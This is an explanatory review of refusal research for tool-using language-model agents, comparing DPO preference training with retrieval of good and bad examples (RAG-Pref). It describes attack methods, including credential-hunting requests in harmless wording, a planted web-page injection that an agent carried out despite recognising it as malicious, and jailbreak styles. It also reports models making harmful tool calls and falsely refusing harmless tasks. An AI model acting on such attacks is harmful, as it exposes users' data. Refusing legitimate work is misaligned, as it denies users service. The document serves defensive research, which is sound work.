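# Retrieved examples at inference as an alternative to preference training for refusals in language models

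## Refusals, preference training, retrieval and tool-using agents

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, mostly with requests for harmful text in mind. Refusal is harder to get right when the model is an agent, a system that can act through software tools, for instance by opening and changing files. Suppose a user asks a file-handling agent, in friendly and ordinary language, for a quick look through a server's logs and mentions that some login details might turn up there. A careful model should decline, because the user wants it to hunt for credentials and has shown no right to them. Halloran (2026), in *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave a request of this kind to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The model offered to help both before and after Halloran trained it to refuse such requests.

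A developer can change how a language model answers by training it further on examples of good and bad answers. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. The developer can also leave the weights unchanged and put such examples into the prompt each time someone uses the model. The first approach is called training-based and the second training-free, though Halloran's papers call them "offline" and "online". Halloran's own training-free method, RAG-Pref, looks up examples to follow and examples to avoid for every request and adds them to the prompt. Whether RAG-Pref can replace preference training or only add to it depends on what a refusal has to achieve.

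### Refusal guardrails and false refusals

A refusal guardrail is a model's own disposition to decline harmful requests and comply with harmless ones. Scanners and monitors that inspect a model's traffic do a related job, but they are separate software, and the model itself may have no guardrail.

The definition requires compliance as well as refusal. A false refusal occurs when a model declines a harmless request. In a typical case from *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a programmer asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program, and the model reacts to the word "kill". The paper describes how stronger safety training can make models reject more of these questions as well as more harmful ones. Researchers measure false refusals with XSTest and OR-Bench, two test sets that *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes as harmless prompts with risky-looking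 wording.

The answers that developers train on may be part of the cause. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits a safe answer into a refusal statement, usually a stock phrase, and a rationale that explains it. It identifies the statement as a significant contributor to false refusals. This is relevant to the experiments with agents because Halloran (2025), in *MCP Safety Training*, used one fixed refusal message as the preferred answer to every harmful request in his training data.

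A refusal rate is a poor measure by itself, because a model that declined everything would score 100%. According to Halloran, Meta evaluated its Llama 3 models on both the violation rate (the share of harmful prompts that the model complied with) and the false refusal rate (the share of harmless prompts that it declined). Evaluators also need a rule for what counts as declining, because a model may reply that it has no suitable tool and then explain how somebody else could do the job. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts such replies as non-refusals unless they also reject the request as harmful.

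### How a tool call turns a bad answer into a bad action

A model without tools can only suggest steps, and the user has to carry them out. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) identifies this as the problem the AI company Anthropic set out to solve in 2024 with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data through programs called servers. Under the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), a server can offer data, message templates, and tools, which are functions the model can execute.

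The application typically gives the model a list of tools with short descriptions. To use one, the model writes the tool's name and its arguments, such as a file path, in a fixed format. The application passes this text to the server, which runs the function and returns the result. The result is added to the conversation, and the model continues from there. Halloran's experiments involve ten file tools, including ones that read, write, edit, move and search for files. A later revision of the Model Context Protocol, announced on its blog and dated 28 July 2026, reworks the core and makes authorization stricter. Authorization limits who may connect to what, but it does not determine whether the model should agree to a request from someone who is already connected.

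A harmful tool call can do damage directly, whereas harmful text does damage only if a person acts on it. By the time anyone sees the agent's reply, the server may already have returned the contents of a password file or overwritten a configuration file.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) documents open-weight models that issued a tool call for a harmful request and then declined the request in words. In a small pilot, the researchers trained models on plain written refusals, with no tool calls in the training data, and measured how often harmful requests still led to a call. The rate fell by 19.6 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, by 54.8 in Hermes-3 and by 61.5 in Mistral-Nemo-12B. It also fell in Llama-3.2-3B, but that model's call rate on benign requests dropped to 80.7%. These are single training runs, so the exact sizes deserve little weight, but they suggest that training a model to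 refuse in writing sometimes carries over to its actions, though not reliably.

Tool use may itself make models less likely to refuse when they should. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) compares models that take both images and text, with and without tools, on three safety benchmarks, and finds more failures to refuse with tools. One explanation in the paper is that the original request becomes less salient as tool results accumulate. Repeating the request and the image just before the final response reversed part of the increase in failures. This is modest evidence for prompt-based approaches, since the repetition changed only the model's input.

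### Three kinds of threat

In an openly harmful request, the user states the harmful purpose or uses words that reveal it. Safety training has concentrated on these requests, and models handle them fairly well.

A falsely benign attack, such as the request about the logs, is a harmful request to a tool-using model that avoids the phrases that usually trigger refusal. Halloran cites earlier tests he ran with Radosevich, in which Llama-3.3-70B declined requests containing words such as "hack" or "steal" but completed the same requests without those words. Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, declined an attack when it was encoded but carried it out when it was in plain text. In both cases, refusal seems to have depended on how suspicious the request looked. Falsely benign attacks are difficult for any guardrail to handle because system administrators routinely read logs and edit configuration files.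 A model that learns to decline every request mentioning logs would block some attacks but also refuse legitimate work.

In indirect prompt injection, the malicious instruction sits in a web page, a file or a tool result, and the user, who is the victim, may never see it. Halloran demonstrated this on the Claude desktop application with a recipe page that contained a malicious instruction. The user asked the agent to save the page to a searchable database. When the user later asked about a topic the attacker had chosen in advance, the search retrieved the planted text and the agent acted on it. In one of his two demonstrations, the model's output indicated that the instruction was malicious, but the agent still carried it out.

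Halloran also applies "falsely benign" to planted instructions, and classes falsely benign attacks as prompt injections. For a retrieval-based method, it matters whether the attack is in the user's request or in planted instructions. If the user's request is the attack, a search based on that request uses the text of the attack. With an injection, the user's request is harmless, so the search will tend to find examples suited to a harmless request.

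### Changing the weights: preference pairs and DPO

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same request, one preferred and one dispreferred. In Halloran's data, the preferred response to a harmful request is a refusal, and the dispreferred response is the tool calls that would carry out the attack. For a harmless request, the preferred response is the correct tool call, and the dispreferred response is the same call with the tool swapped for its functional opposite, such as writing a file instead of reading it.

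The older way to use such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a separate reward model that scores responses, and then train the language model to score highly without drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their derivation begins with the best possible solution to the RLHF problem, which has a known form:

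$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \,/\, Z(x)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to request $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term in $Z(x)$. That last term is very expensive to compute, but it is the same for every response to a given request. The standard Bradley–Terry model of human choice uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), which training minimises:

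$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The preferred response is $y_w$ and the dispreferred one $y_l$. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, with $\theta$ standing for its weights. The ratio $\rho(y)$ compares how likely a response is now with how likely it was under the reference model. The logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. (Halloran's 2026 paper prints the same expression, minus sign included, with an instruction to maximise it. This must be a slip, since maximising it would favour the dispreferred responses and his trained models refused more.)

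In a simple example, the reference model gives the refusal of a harmful request a probability of 0.02 and the harmful tool call 0.10. Real responses run to many tokens and have far smaller probabilities, but the loss depends only on the ratios of the trained model's probabilities to the reference model's. Before training the two models are identical, so the logarithms of both ratios are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. Training then quadruples the probability of the refusal to 0.08 and halves that of the tool call to 0.05. The difference between the logarithms is now $\log 4 - \log 0.5$, or 2.08. With $\beta = 0.1$ this becomes 0.208, $\sigma$ gives 0.552, and the loss is 0.595. The pair's effect on the weights is proportional to how wrongly the model still ranks the two responses, and that factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.448.

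Because the loss depends only on the gap, training can reduce it while making the refusal less likely. Suppose instead that the refusal falls to 0.01 and the tool call falls much further, to 0.00625. The ratios are now one half and one sixteenth, the difference between the logarithms is again 2.08, and the loss is again 0.595. The refusal is less likely than before training, and about ten percentage points of probability have moved to responses outside the pair, some of which may be harmful. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. In one of their experiments, preference training meant to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse cut its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, from 74.4% to 33.4%.

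Displacement is worst when the model's internal representations of the two responses are very similar, and Razin and colleagues largely prevented the damage by removing such pairs. A refusal and a tool call have little in common, so displacement is probably not much of a concern for Halloran's harmful requests. It seems more likely for his harmless requests, where the two responses may differ by little more than the name of a tool.

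Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, report severe overfitting in safety training and trace it to the model understanding one response in a pair better than the other. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* argues from an analysis of the gradients that the DPO loss is poorly suited to learning refusals in particular. DPO is still a common choice, so it is a reasonable baseline for a training-free method, though perhaps not the strongest one available.

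*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety label to each response. Training swaps the two responses in a pair when only the preferred one is unsafe, and drops the pair when both are. When one response is safe and the other unsafe, the loss also includes a margin that pushes them further apart.

### Changing the prompt: demonstrations and retrieval

A language model's output depends on its weights and its prompt. DPO changes the weights, replacing $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ with $\pi_{\theta'}(y \mid x)$ for the same request $x$. A developer can also keep $\theta$ and add text $z$ to the prompt, which gives $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)$. If $z$ contains demonstrations, which are examples of how to respond, the model tends to continue in the same manner. This effect, called in-context learning, lasts as long as the examples stay in the prompt.

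Very few examples can be enough. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites URIAL, which uses three demonstrations and one system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's message) and came close to fine-tuned models in its developers' tests. But three fixed examples cannot resemble every request. Pasting all 2,070 requests from Halloran's training set into the prompt would not solve this, because models limit the length of their input, to 4,096 tokens for the older LLaMA-2-13B. Pan and colleagues also warn that very long inputs can make a model's output drift in meaning even when they fit.

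Retrieval selects a few examples for each request from a searchable collection called an example store. An embedding model first converts every stored text into a vector, a list of numbers. It is trained to give texts with similar meanings nearby vectors. When a request arrives, the same model converts it too, and the system retrieves the $k$ examples with the nearest vectors. With two numbers per text, a request at (0.8, 0.6) is 0.22 from an example at (0.9, 0.4), 0.28 from one at (0.6, 0.8) and 1.33 from one at (−0.5, 0.9). If $k$ is 2, the system adds the first two examples to the prompt. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, but the procedure is the same. Adding retrieved text to a prompt is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and it is usually used to supply a model with facts from documents.

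Nearness in this sense mostly reflects similarity of topic. A request to search logs for stolen credentials may well be close to a request to search them for a disk error, and distance alone will not separate the harmful request from the harmless one. The model still has to distinguish the two using the examples it receives.

### Retrieval among the training-free methods

Pan and colleagues sort training-free methods by when they intervene. Some change or screen the input before the model generates anything. These include URIAL and OPO, which retrieves relevant norms because human values vary with time and place. RAG-Pref fits the same class. These methods work even with closed models that users can only prompt, but they depend on a handful of examples or hand-written instructions and may generalise badly.

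Other methods intervene during decoding, as the model picks each token, by altering the next token's probabilities or the network's internal activations. OPAD, for example, shifts token probabilities towards stated principles. Such methods give finer control but often need access to the model's internals. A last group corrects or filters the answer after generation, which adds a delay.

The survey includes a small comparison of one method from each class on llama2-7b-chat, a 2023 Meta model. URIAL supplies demonstrations, SCANS adjusts activations during decoding, and RA-LLM adds a safety check that randomly drops parts of the request. SafeDecoding is the fine-tuning method.

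| Method | Type | Harmful questions resisted (AdvBench) | Adversarial attacks resisted (SafeEdit) | Harmless questions refused (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 99.78% | 37.60% | 5.05% |
| SafeDecoding | Training-based | 100.00% | 94.60% | 54.44% |
| URIAL | Before decoding | 99.34% | 66.60% | 15.94% |
| SCANS | During decoding | 99.34% | 97.80% | 0.80% |
| RA-LLM | After decoding | 100.00% | 98.00% | 36.12% |

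The original model left no room for improvement on openly harmful questions. The demonstrations helped considerably under adversarial attack, though less than anything else in the table, and they tripled false refusals. The fine-tuned model refused more than half of the harmless questions. The comparison covers only one method per class on one old model, so the results are better evidence about these methods than about their classes. None of the three test sets involves tool use.

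Pan and colleagues also object that training-free methods cannot draw on large collections of alignment data, and so may fail on unfamiliar or difficult cases. Retrieval partly addresses this, because an example store can hold every pair that a developer would otherwise have used for DPO, and the developer can add a new attack to it without another training run. But the model receives only the nearest few examples for each request, and it has to process them again every time.

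## Fixed demonstrations of refusal: when examples in the prompt help and when they harm

The simplest way to use demonstrations is to pick a few and put the same ones before every request. RAG-Pref changes the examples for each request, but both methods assume that a model refuses better when its prompt includes good refusals. Early experiments mostly supported this assumption. Later ones found that examples of refusal made a model less safe under some system prompts, and ordinary retrieved documents can also make a model less safe.

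### From untuned models to in-context defence

Early work used base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions or refuse. Given a question, a base model may continue with more questions. Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, gave the base version of Llama-2 13B an average of 9.4 demonstrations per request, retrieved from about 9,700 questions with answers by ChatGPT. With GPT-4 as judge, the model's answers beat those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, 78.4% of the time, compared with 11.4% without examples. Random examples reached 62.9%, so most of the gain came from having any examples, and less came from their similarity to the request.

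Han also asked the model to insult and swear at the user. ChatGPT had declined the first two of the five nearest examples and answered the other three, which were harmless. The model sometimes declined and sometimes swore. Han suspects that this mixture of refusals and ordinary answers caused the inconsistency. That seems plausible, since nothing in the prompt indicated which examples the new request resembled, but the evidence is only a handful of responses to one request.

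Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, introduced URIAL, the method with three fixed demonstrations. They first compared base models with their tuned versions token by token. At 77.7% of positions, the tuned model's token was also the base model's most probable one. Most of the large differences were in words of style and caution, such as "However" and "sorry". They inferred that a prompt might supply the missing style and caution. URIAL's prompt has 1,011 tokens and includes one example in which the assistant declines to help with revenge, explains why and suggests something better. With this prompt, base Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 out of 5 across six qualities, compared with 4.44 for the official tuned version.

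The base version of Llama-2-7B scored 1.57 on safety with no examples, 2.17 with examples retrieved from a large general collection, and 4.29 with URIAL. URIAL includes a demonstration of refusal, but it also has a system prompt that asks for harmless answers, and the retrieval version had no system prompt. Lin and colleagues tested the larger Llama-2-70B with the system prompt and a single example about renewable energy, and it scored 4.88 on safety, against 1.50 with neither. That prompt contained no example of a refusal, so the system prompt probably accounts for much of URIAL's safety gain.

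In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to protect models that already had refusal guardrails from jailbreaks, which are attacks that reword or wrap a harmful request so that the model answers it. Their in-context defence puts one or two harmful requests, each followed by a refusal, before the user's message.

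How well the demonstrations worked depended on the model and the attack. One attack adds a string of text that the attacker has worked out on other models. Two demonstrations cut its success rate from 21% to 0% on Llama-2 and from 60% to 4% on Vicuna, another open model, but only from 35% to 21% on Qwen. In a second attack, another language model keeps rewriting the request, and the success rate on Vicuna fell only from 59% to 48%. Wei and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. The average success rate of one of these fell from 65% to 40%. The demonstrations came from the same collection as the test requests, so the results may slightly overstate how well the defence works.

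The defence added at most 2% to the running time, and scores on two general test sets barely changed. Wei and colleagues took the stable scores as a sign that the defence does not make models reject harmless prompts. But neither set tests how models respond to harmless requests with alarming wording, so the defence's effect on false refusals is still uncertain.

To explain why so few examples can matter, Wei and colleagues treat a model as a mixture of two sources of answers:

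$$P = \lambda P_H + (1-\lambda)\,P_S$$

Here $P_H$ produces harmful answers, $P_S$ produces safe ones, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the harmful source. A refusal is much more likely to come from the safe source, so reading one shifts the weights in the way that evidence would. If each refusal is at least $e^{\Delta}$ times likelier under the safe source, then after $k$ demonstrations the odds that the next answer comes from the safe source are at least

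$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\; e^{k\Delta}$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2, so the odds are 4 to 1 in favor of the safe source, and each refusal is three times as likely under that source as under the harmful one. One demonstration raises the odds to 12 to 1, and a second raises them to 36 to 1. The chance of drawing on the harmful source falls from 20% to 7.7% and then to 2.7%.

The model rests on the assumption that examples affect only these weights. If so, a harmless example, such as a question about the capital of France, should have almost no effect, because a safe assistant and a harmful one would give the same answer.

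### The same examples under two system prompts

In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested harmless examples as well as refusals, and combined each kind with two system prompts. The role prompt describes the model as "a safe, helpful, and harmless AI assistant" that should put the user's safety first and refuse harmful requests. The task prompt begins "Your task is to provide helpful, accurate, and safe responses" and adds that the model must refuse anything that could cause harm.

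The harmless set has three ordinary exchanges, including one about the capital of France, and the refusal set has three harmful questions, each followed by a refusal. Wang and colleagues applied six jailbreaks to each of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, for 3,120 prompts in total. Three of the jailbreaks tell the model to play a character without scruples. The others dictate how the answer must begin, forbid the usual refusal phrases, or recast the request as poetry. A separate safety model then judged each response.

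They report results for every combination on five open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Pangu is a Huawei model, and the "thinking" version of Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it answers. The figures are the percentages of safe responses under attack.

| Model | No defence | Role prompt | Role + harmless examples | Role + refusals | Task prompt | Task + harmless examples | Task + refusals |
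|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 84.3 | 94.9 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 94.1 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 97.8 | 82.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 86.5 | 95.5 | 95.1 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 83.0 | 92.8 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 79.0 | 94.6 | 95.2 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 75.3 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 52.0 | 90.8 | 85.8 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 72.5 | 61.5 |

Both system prompts helped every model. Adding examples to the task prompt usually undid part of the benefit, and sometimes all of it. Qwen-7B-Chat fell from 96.5% to 75.3% after three harmless exchanges, which is lower than its rate with no defence. Llama-2 also ended up below its rate with no defence. Refusal examples made the task prompt less effective on four of the five models, even though every example showed the behaviour the prompt asked for.

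Wang and colleagues report that examples have opposite effects on the two prompts, raising the role prompt's rate by an average of 2.0 to 2.2 percentage points and lowering the task prompt's by 6.6 to 8.7. These averages are not comparable, because those for the role prompt exclude the thinking model and those for the task prompt include it. The 2.0 figure also seems to exclude Llama-2, since the average for the four ordinary models is 1.4. With all five models included for both prompts, harmless examples raise the role prompt's rate by 0.1 points and refusal examples lower it by 0.9, while the task prompt's losses remain 6.6 and 8.7.

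The pattern is similar across all four of the study's test collections. On average, both kinds of example slightly lower the rate under the role prompt (by 0.6 and 0.9 points), while under the task prompt harmless examples lower it by 3.0 points and refusals by 4.0. The evidence that examples harm the task prompt is therefore stronger than the evidence that they help the role prompt, though the harm has exceptions. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, examples raised Qwen3-8B's rate under the task prompt from 84.8% to 93.2%.

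The thinking model got worse in all four combinations. Wang and colleagues suggest that each reasoning step gives an attack another chance to succeed. They tested only one thinking model with examples, so the result may be specific to Qwen3.

### Why the two prompts might differ

For the role prompt, Wang and colleagues give a Bayesian explanation close to that of Wei and colleagues. The prompt makes a safe assistant the likeliest author of the text, and safe examples are further evidence for it. For the task prompt they propose that examples dilute attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the earlier tokens when it produces the next one. Attention weights add up to one, so new text must take some weight from the old. If the instruction has $L_0$ tokens and the examples have $L_F$, they estimate the instruction's share as proportional to

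$$\frac{L_0}{L_0 + L_F}$$

With a 30-token instruction and 90 tokens of examples, this ratio is a quarter.

However, both arguments apply to both prompts. The role prompt is about as long as the task prompt and sits in the same place, so examples should dilute it just as much. Safe examples ought also to be evidence for a safe assistant whichever prompt comes first. Wang and colleagues reply that a role is spread over several words, such as "safe" and "assistant", which examples can reinforce, while a task depends on one explicit instruction. But their role prompt also contains an explicit instruction to refuse. They did not measure attention, and they describe the mechanisms as hypotheses.

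They also argue that refusal examples do more damage to the task prompt than harmless ones because refusal examples are longer. But the four ordinary models lose about 7 points with either kind, and of the two examples the paper prints, one of each kind, the harmless one is slightly longer.

The study tested only one wording of each prompt, so some detail other than the difference between a role and a task could explain the result. It does show that the same three examples can help a model under one safety instruction and hurt it under another with nearly the same meaning. Wei and colleagues' explanation cannot account for this, or for a drop of 21 points after three harmless exchanges.

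Wei and colleagues tested examples without either safety prompt, but Wang and colleagues did not, so the two studies do not directly conflict. Wang and colleagues also report refusals on XSTest for each model but not for each combination of prompt and examples, so some of the higher safety rates may have come with more false refusals.

### Retrieved documents can weaken refusals too

Unlike demonstrations, retrieved documents do not show a model how to respond. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested how retrieving documents from a trustworthy collection affects the safety of answers, using 5,592 harmful questions and eleven models. For each question, they retrieved five paragraphs from the English Wikipedia with a keyword search and instructed the model to answer only from them. They used a safety classifier to judge the answers.

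Eight of the eleven models gave far more unsafe answers when given documents. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained the most robust.

Most of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers (81.8%) came on questions for which every paragraph retrieved from Wikipedia was safe. An and colleagues had two models check the paragraphs, and only 5.3% of questions had at least one unsafe paragraph. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 31.5% of those questions and to 7.9% of the others, which is still far above its 0.3% rate without retrieval.

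An and colleagues investigated three factors that affect safety when a model is given documents. Models that were safer without documents mostly stayed safer with them. The safety of the documents also mattered, as the figures for Llama-3-8B show. So did the model's skill in working from documents, because a model that lacks this skill may give few unsafe answers without recognising harm. Gemma-7B's rate of unsafe answers hardly changed, but it also declined 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the paragraphs, so it was probably failing at the task more than recognising harm.

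An and colleagues noticed two patterns in the unsafe answers that followed safe documents. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as by turning a passage about police tracking devices into advice on avoiding them. Sometimes it added its own knowledge despite being told to use only the documents. They suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, does not carry over well to summarising sources. A single document could change the model's behaviour, and more documents tended to make it worse.

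In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated some of these causes by choosing which documents the models received. They asked five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. All five models gave unsafe answers most often when the documents included the answer. On-topic documents without the answer clearly raised the rate of unsafe answers only for Qwen-2.5-7B. The rates for three of the other models stayed at or below their usual levels, and Phi-4's rose slightly from a very low level.

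Random documents gave the safest results, so extra length alone does not seem to be the cause. But the results were safe partly because the model replied that the documents did not cover the subject, which is weak evidence of whether it would refuse if it had the information.

These results narrow An and colleagues' finding but don't overturn it. The two checking models looked for harmful paragraphs, and a paragraph can contain a useful answer without looking harmful. Some documents that An and colleagues counted as safe may therefore have contained answers, like the answer-bearing documents in the later experiment. The experiments also used different models, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran theirs only once.

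### From fixed examples to retrieved ones

The experiments suggest that whether examples help or harm depends on what they contain, how the prompt labels them and what instruction surrounds them. The evidence for content and instruction is fairly direct. Documents with the answer did more harm than documents without it, and the same examples had different effects under two system prompts. The evidence for labelling is weaker because it rests mainly on Han's inconsistent refusals, and none of these studies compared labelled examples with the same examples unlabelled.

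Retrieval makes the examples in a prompt harder to control. A developer can test a fixed prompt once, with its examples and system prompt together, before anyone uses it. A retrieval system builds a new prompt for every request, and a good average score could hide requests where the examples did harm. Those requests are likely to include falsely benign attacks, because the search may return refusals alongside ordinary tool calls, a mixture like the one in Han's test.

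An attacker can also influence which examples are selected. An and colleagues optimised additions to harmful requests so that Llama-3-8B would answer them when given a particular set of documents. The additions worked less well in use, partly because they changed which documents the search found. That effect was accidental, and an attacker who could query the example store might deliberately look for wordings that retrieve examples unhelpful to the defence.

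Labels matter more when the examples include bad responses, because demonstrations of compliance with harmful requests can weaken refusals, as Wei and colleagues found. RAG-Pref deliberately puts dispreferred responses, including harmful tool calls, in the prompt, and relies on labels and an instruction to make the model treat them as mistakes to avoid. If the model overlooks either, those responses can serve as worked examples of the attack.

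## RAG-Pref: retrieving examples to follow and examples to avoid

RAG-Pref keeps good and bad examples in separate stores and searches both for every request. Halloran introduced it in 2025 for agents with file tools. His 2026 work on it has appeared under two titles, and *Leveraging RAG for Training-Free Alignment of LLMs* (2026) also presents it as a way to improve ordinary conversational answers. A developer can build it from standard software. It is unclear exactly what the stores contain, because Halloran's descriptions differ, and even less clear why bad examples should help.

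### From request to prompt

The developer first fills one store with preferred examples and another with dispreferred examples. Software cuts long texts into chunks, and an embedding model converts each chunk into a vector. Halloran used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small open embedding model that produces vectors of 384 numbers, with a standard vector database. He set the chunk size to 256 and the overlap to 10, so the end of one chunk reappears at the start of the next. LangChain, the software library he used, normally measures both in characters, which would make a full chunk about 45 words long.

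When a request $x$ arrives, the system goes through five steps:

1. The embedding model converts the request into a vector.
2. The system ranks the entries in each store by their Euclidean (straight-line) distance from that vector.
3. It takes the $k$ nearest entries from the preferred store, $Z^w$, and the $k$ nearest from the dispreferred store, $Z^l$.
4. It writes both sets into the system prompt, under separate headings, below the instruction.
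5. The model generates a response $y$ from $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, Z^w, Z^l)$, with its weights $\theta$ unchanged.

Plain RAG leaves out $Z^l$. The 2026 tests on agents use $k = 2$, which probably means two examples from each store, and the tests on conversation use $k = 8$.

The instruction in the 2026 paper has two sentences. The first tells the model to base its response as closely as possible on the preferred examples. The second reads "Avoid responding in a manner similar to the dispreferred examples." Unlike the safety prompts that Wang and colleagues tested, neither sentence mentions harm or refusal, so the model has to infer from the examples that it can decline.

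Halloran's runs without retrieval use a different system prompt, adapted from a published example of an MCP agent. Turning on RAG-Pref therefore changes the system prompt as well as adding examples. Some of RAG-Pref's effect could come from this change of wording, given how much the surrounding instruction mattered in Wang and colleagues' tests.

### One request worked through

Suppose a user casually asks a file-handling agent to go through a colleague's backup folder and note down any passwords. The table shows three candidates from each store, with invented distances. Both stores come from preference pairs, as in the 2026 description.

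| Store | Candidate example | Distance | Retrieved with $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Request to list a backup folder, with the correct tool call | 0.74 | Yes |
| Preferred | Request to search a mail archive for other people's logins, with a refusal | 0.81 | Yes |
| Preferred | Request to find last year's tax return, with the correct tool call | 1.08 | No |
| Dispreferred | Request to search a mail archive for other people's logins, with tool calls that would do it | 0.78 | Yes |
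| Dispreferred | Request to list a backup folder, with a call to the wrong tool | 0.86 | Yes |
| Dispreferred | Request to alter a system's startup file, with tool calls that would do it | 1.17 | No |

The prompt now contains two earlier requests, each with a good and a bad response. A capable model could infer that listing a folder is fine but collecting other people's logins is not, and that the new request has the same purpose as the second. But the nearest preferred example shows compliance. If the model imitates that example, it lists the folder, which is the first step of the attack.

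Small changes in distance can matter a lot when $k$ is 2. If the tax return example were at 0.79 instead of 1.08, it would replace the refusal. Both preferred examples would then show the agent complying, and the only hint that the agent should refuse would be the harmful tool calls listed as things to avoid. A larger $k$ would make this less likely, but it would also lengthen the prompt and add more examples that have little to do with the request.

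### Two descriptions of the stores

Halloran described the stores differently in 2025. The preferred store held harmless requests from the training set, and the dispreferred store held falsely benign attacks. For the request about passwords, the search would return two ordinary file tasks as examples to follow and two attacks as examples to avoid. None of the examples to follow would be a refusal, so the model would have to identify the new request as closer in purpose to the attacks and refuse without an example to copy.

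In 2026 Halloran described both stores as built from the preference pairs he used for DPO. The preferred store would then hold refusals and correct tool calls, and the dispreferred store would hold harmful tool calls and calls to the wrong tool. This is much closer to the in-context defence of Wei and colleagues, which also shows the model how to refuse.

However, some results are the same in both papers. In 2025 Halloran reported a mean refusal rate of 97% for Llama-3.1-8B with DPO and RAG-Pref together, and 64.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with RAG-Pref alone. The 2026 table gives 0.97 and 0.64 for the same combinations. Since the rates come from randomly sampled responses, two matches suggest that the later paper reuses the earlier runs, in which case the stores in those runs did not change. The 2026 appendix is also ambiguous. It assigns pairs "from the TB and FBA training sets"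 ("truly benign" and "falsely benign attack") to the two stores, which could mean that the harmless set filled one store and the attacks the other, as in 2025.

So the description changed, but the stores may not have. In a comment on the page for *Leveraging RAG for Training-Free Alignment of LLMs*, the author announces the release of the dataset and of code for RAG-Pref, DPO, SafeDPO and OPAD, so other researchers can rerun the method with each kind of store and compare the results.

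The contents of the stores also affect the comparison with plain RAG. In 2025 Halloran built plain RAG's store only from harmless training requests, so every retrieved example came from a task the agent should carry out. The prompt also instructed the model to stay close to those examples, so it would not be surprising if plain RAG made models more willing to comply with attacks. The drop in safety that An and colleagues found had a different cause, since they retrieved documents rather than demonstrations.

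### When all the refusals are the same

Halloran's fixed refusal message causes a problem for similarity search if the store follows the 2026 description, and the size of the problem depends on which text the embedding model converts to vectors.

If each entry contains only a response, all 1,035 refusals have the same vector because they are the same sentence, so they are equally far from any request. The search will either rank them all first and return copies of that sentence, or rank them all behind the nearest tool calls and return none. For a request about files, tool calls that mention files would probably rank first.

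An entry might instead contain both the request and the response. As a simplification, treat the entry's vector as the average of a vector for its request, $q_i$, and a vector for the refusal, $s$. The distance between two refusal entries is then

$$\left\| \frac{q_i + s}{2} - \frac{q_j + s}{2} \right\| = \frac{\| q_i - q_j \|}{2}$$

Two requests that were 1.0 apart are 0.5 apart as entries because they share a refusal. The refusal also moves each entry away from a new request, which contains no refusal. Tool calls move their entries away less because they concern files, as the new request does. Harmless examples could therefore be retrieved when refusals should have been. Real embedding models do not average texts this neatly, but shared wording tends to bring vectors closer.

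A developer could avoid both problems by embedding only the requests and attaching the responses afterwards. The refusal's wording would then not affect the ranking. One search would find the most similar earlier requests, and the prompt could show the good and bad responses to each side by side.

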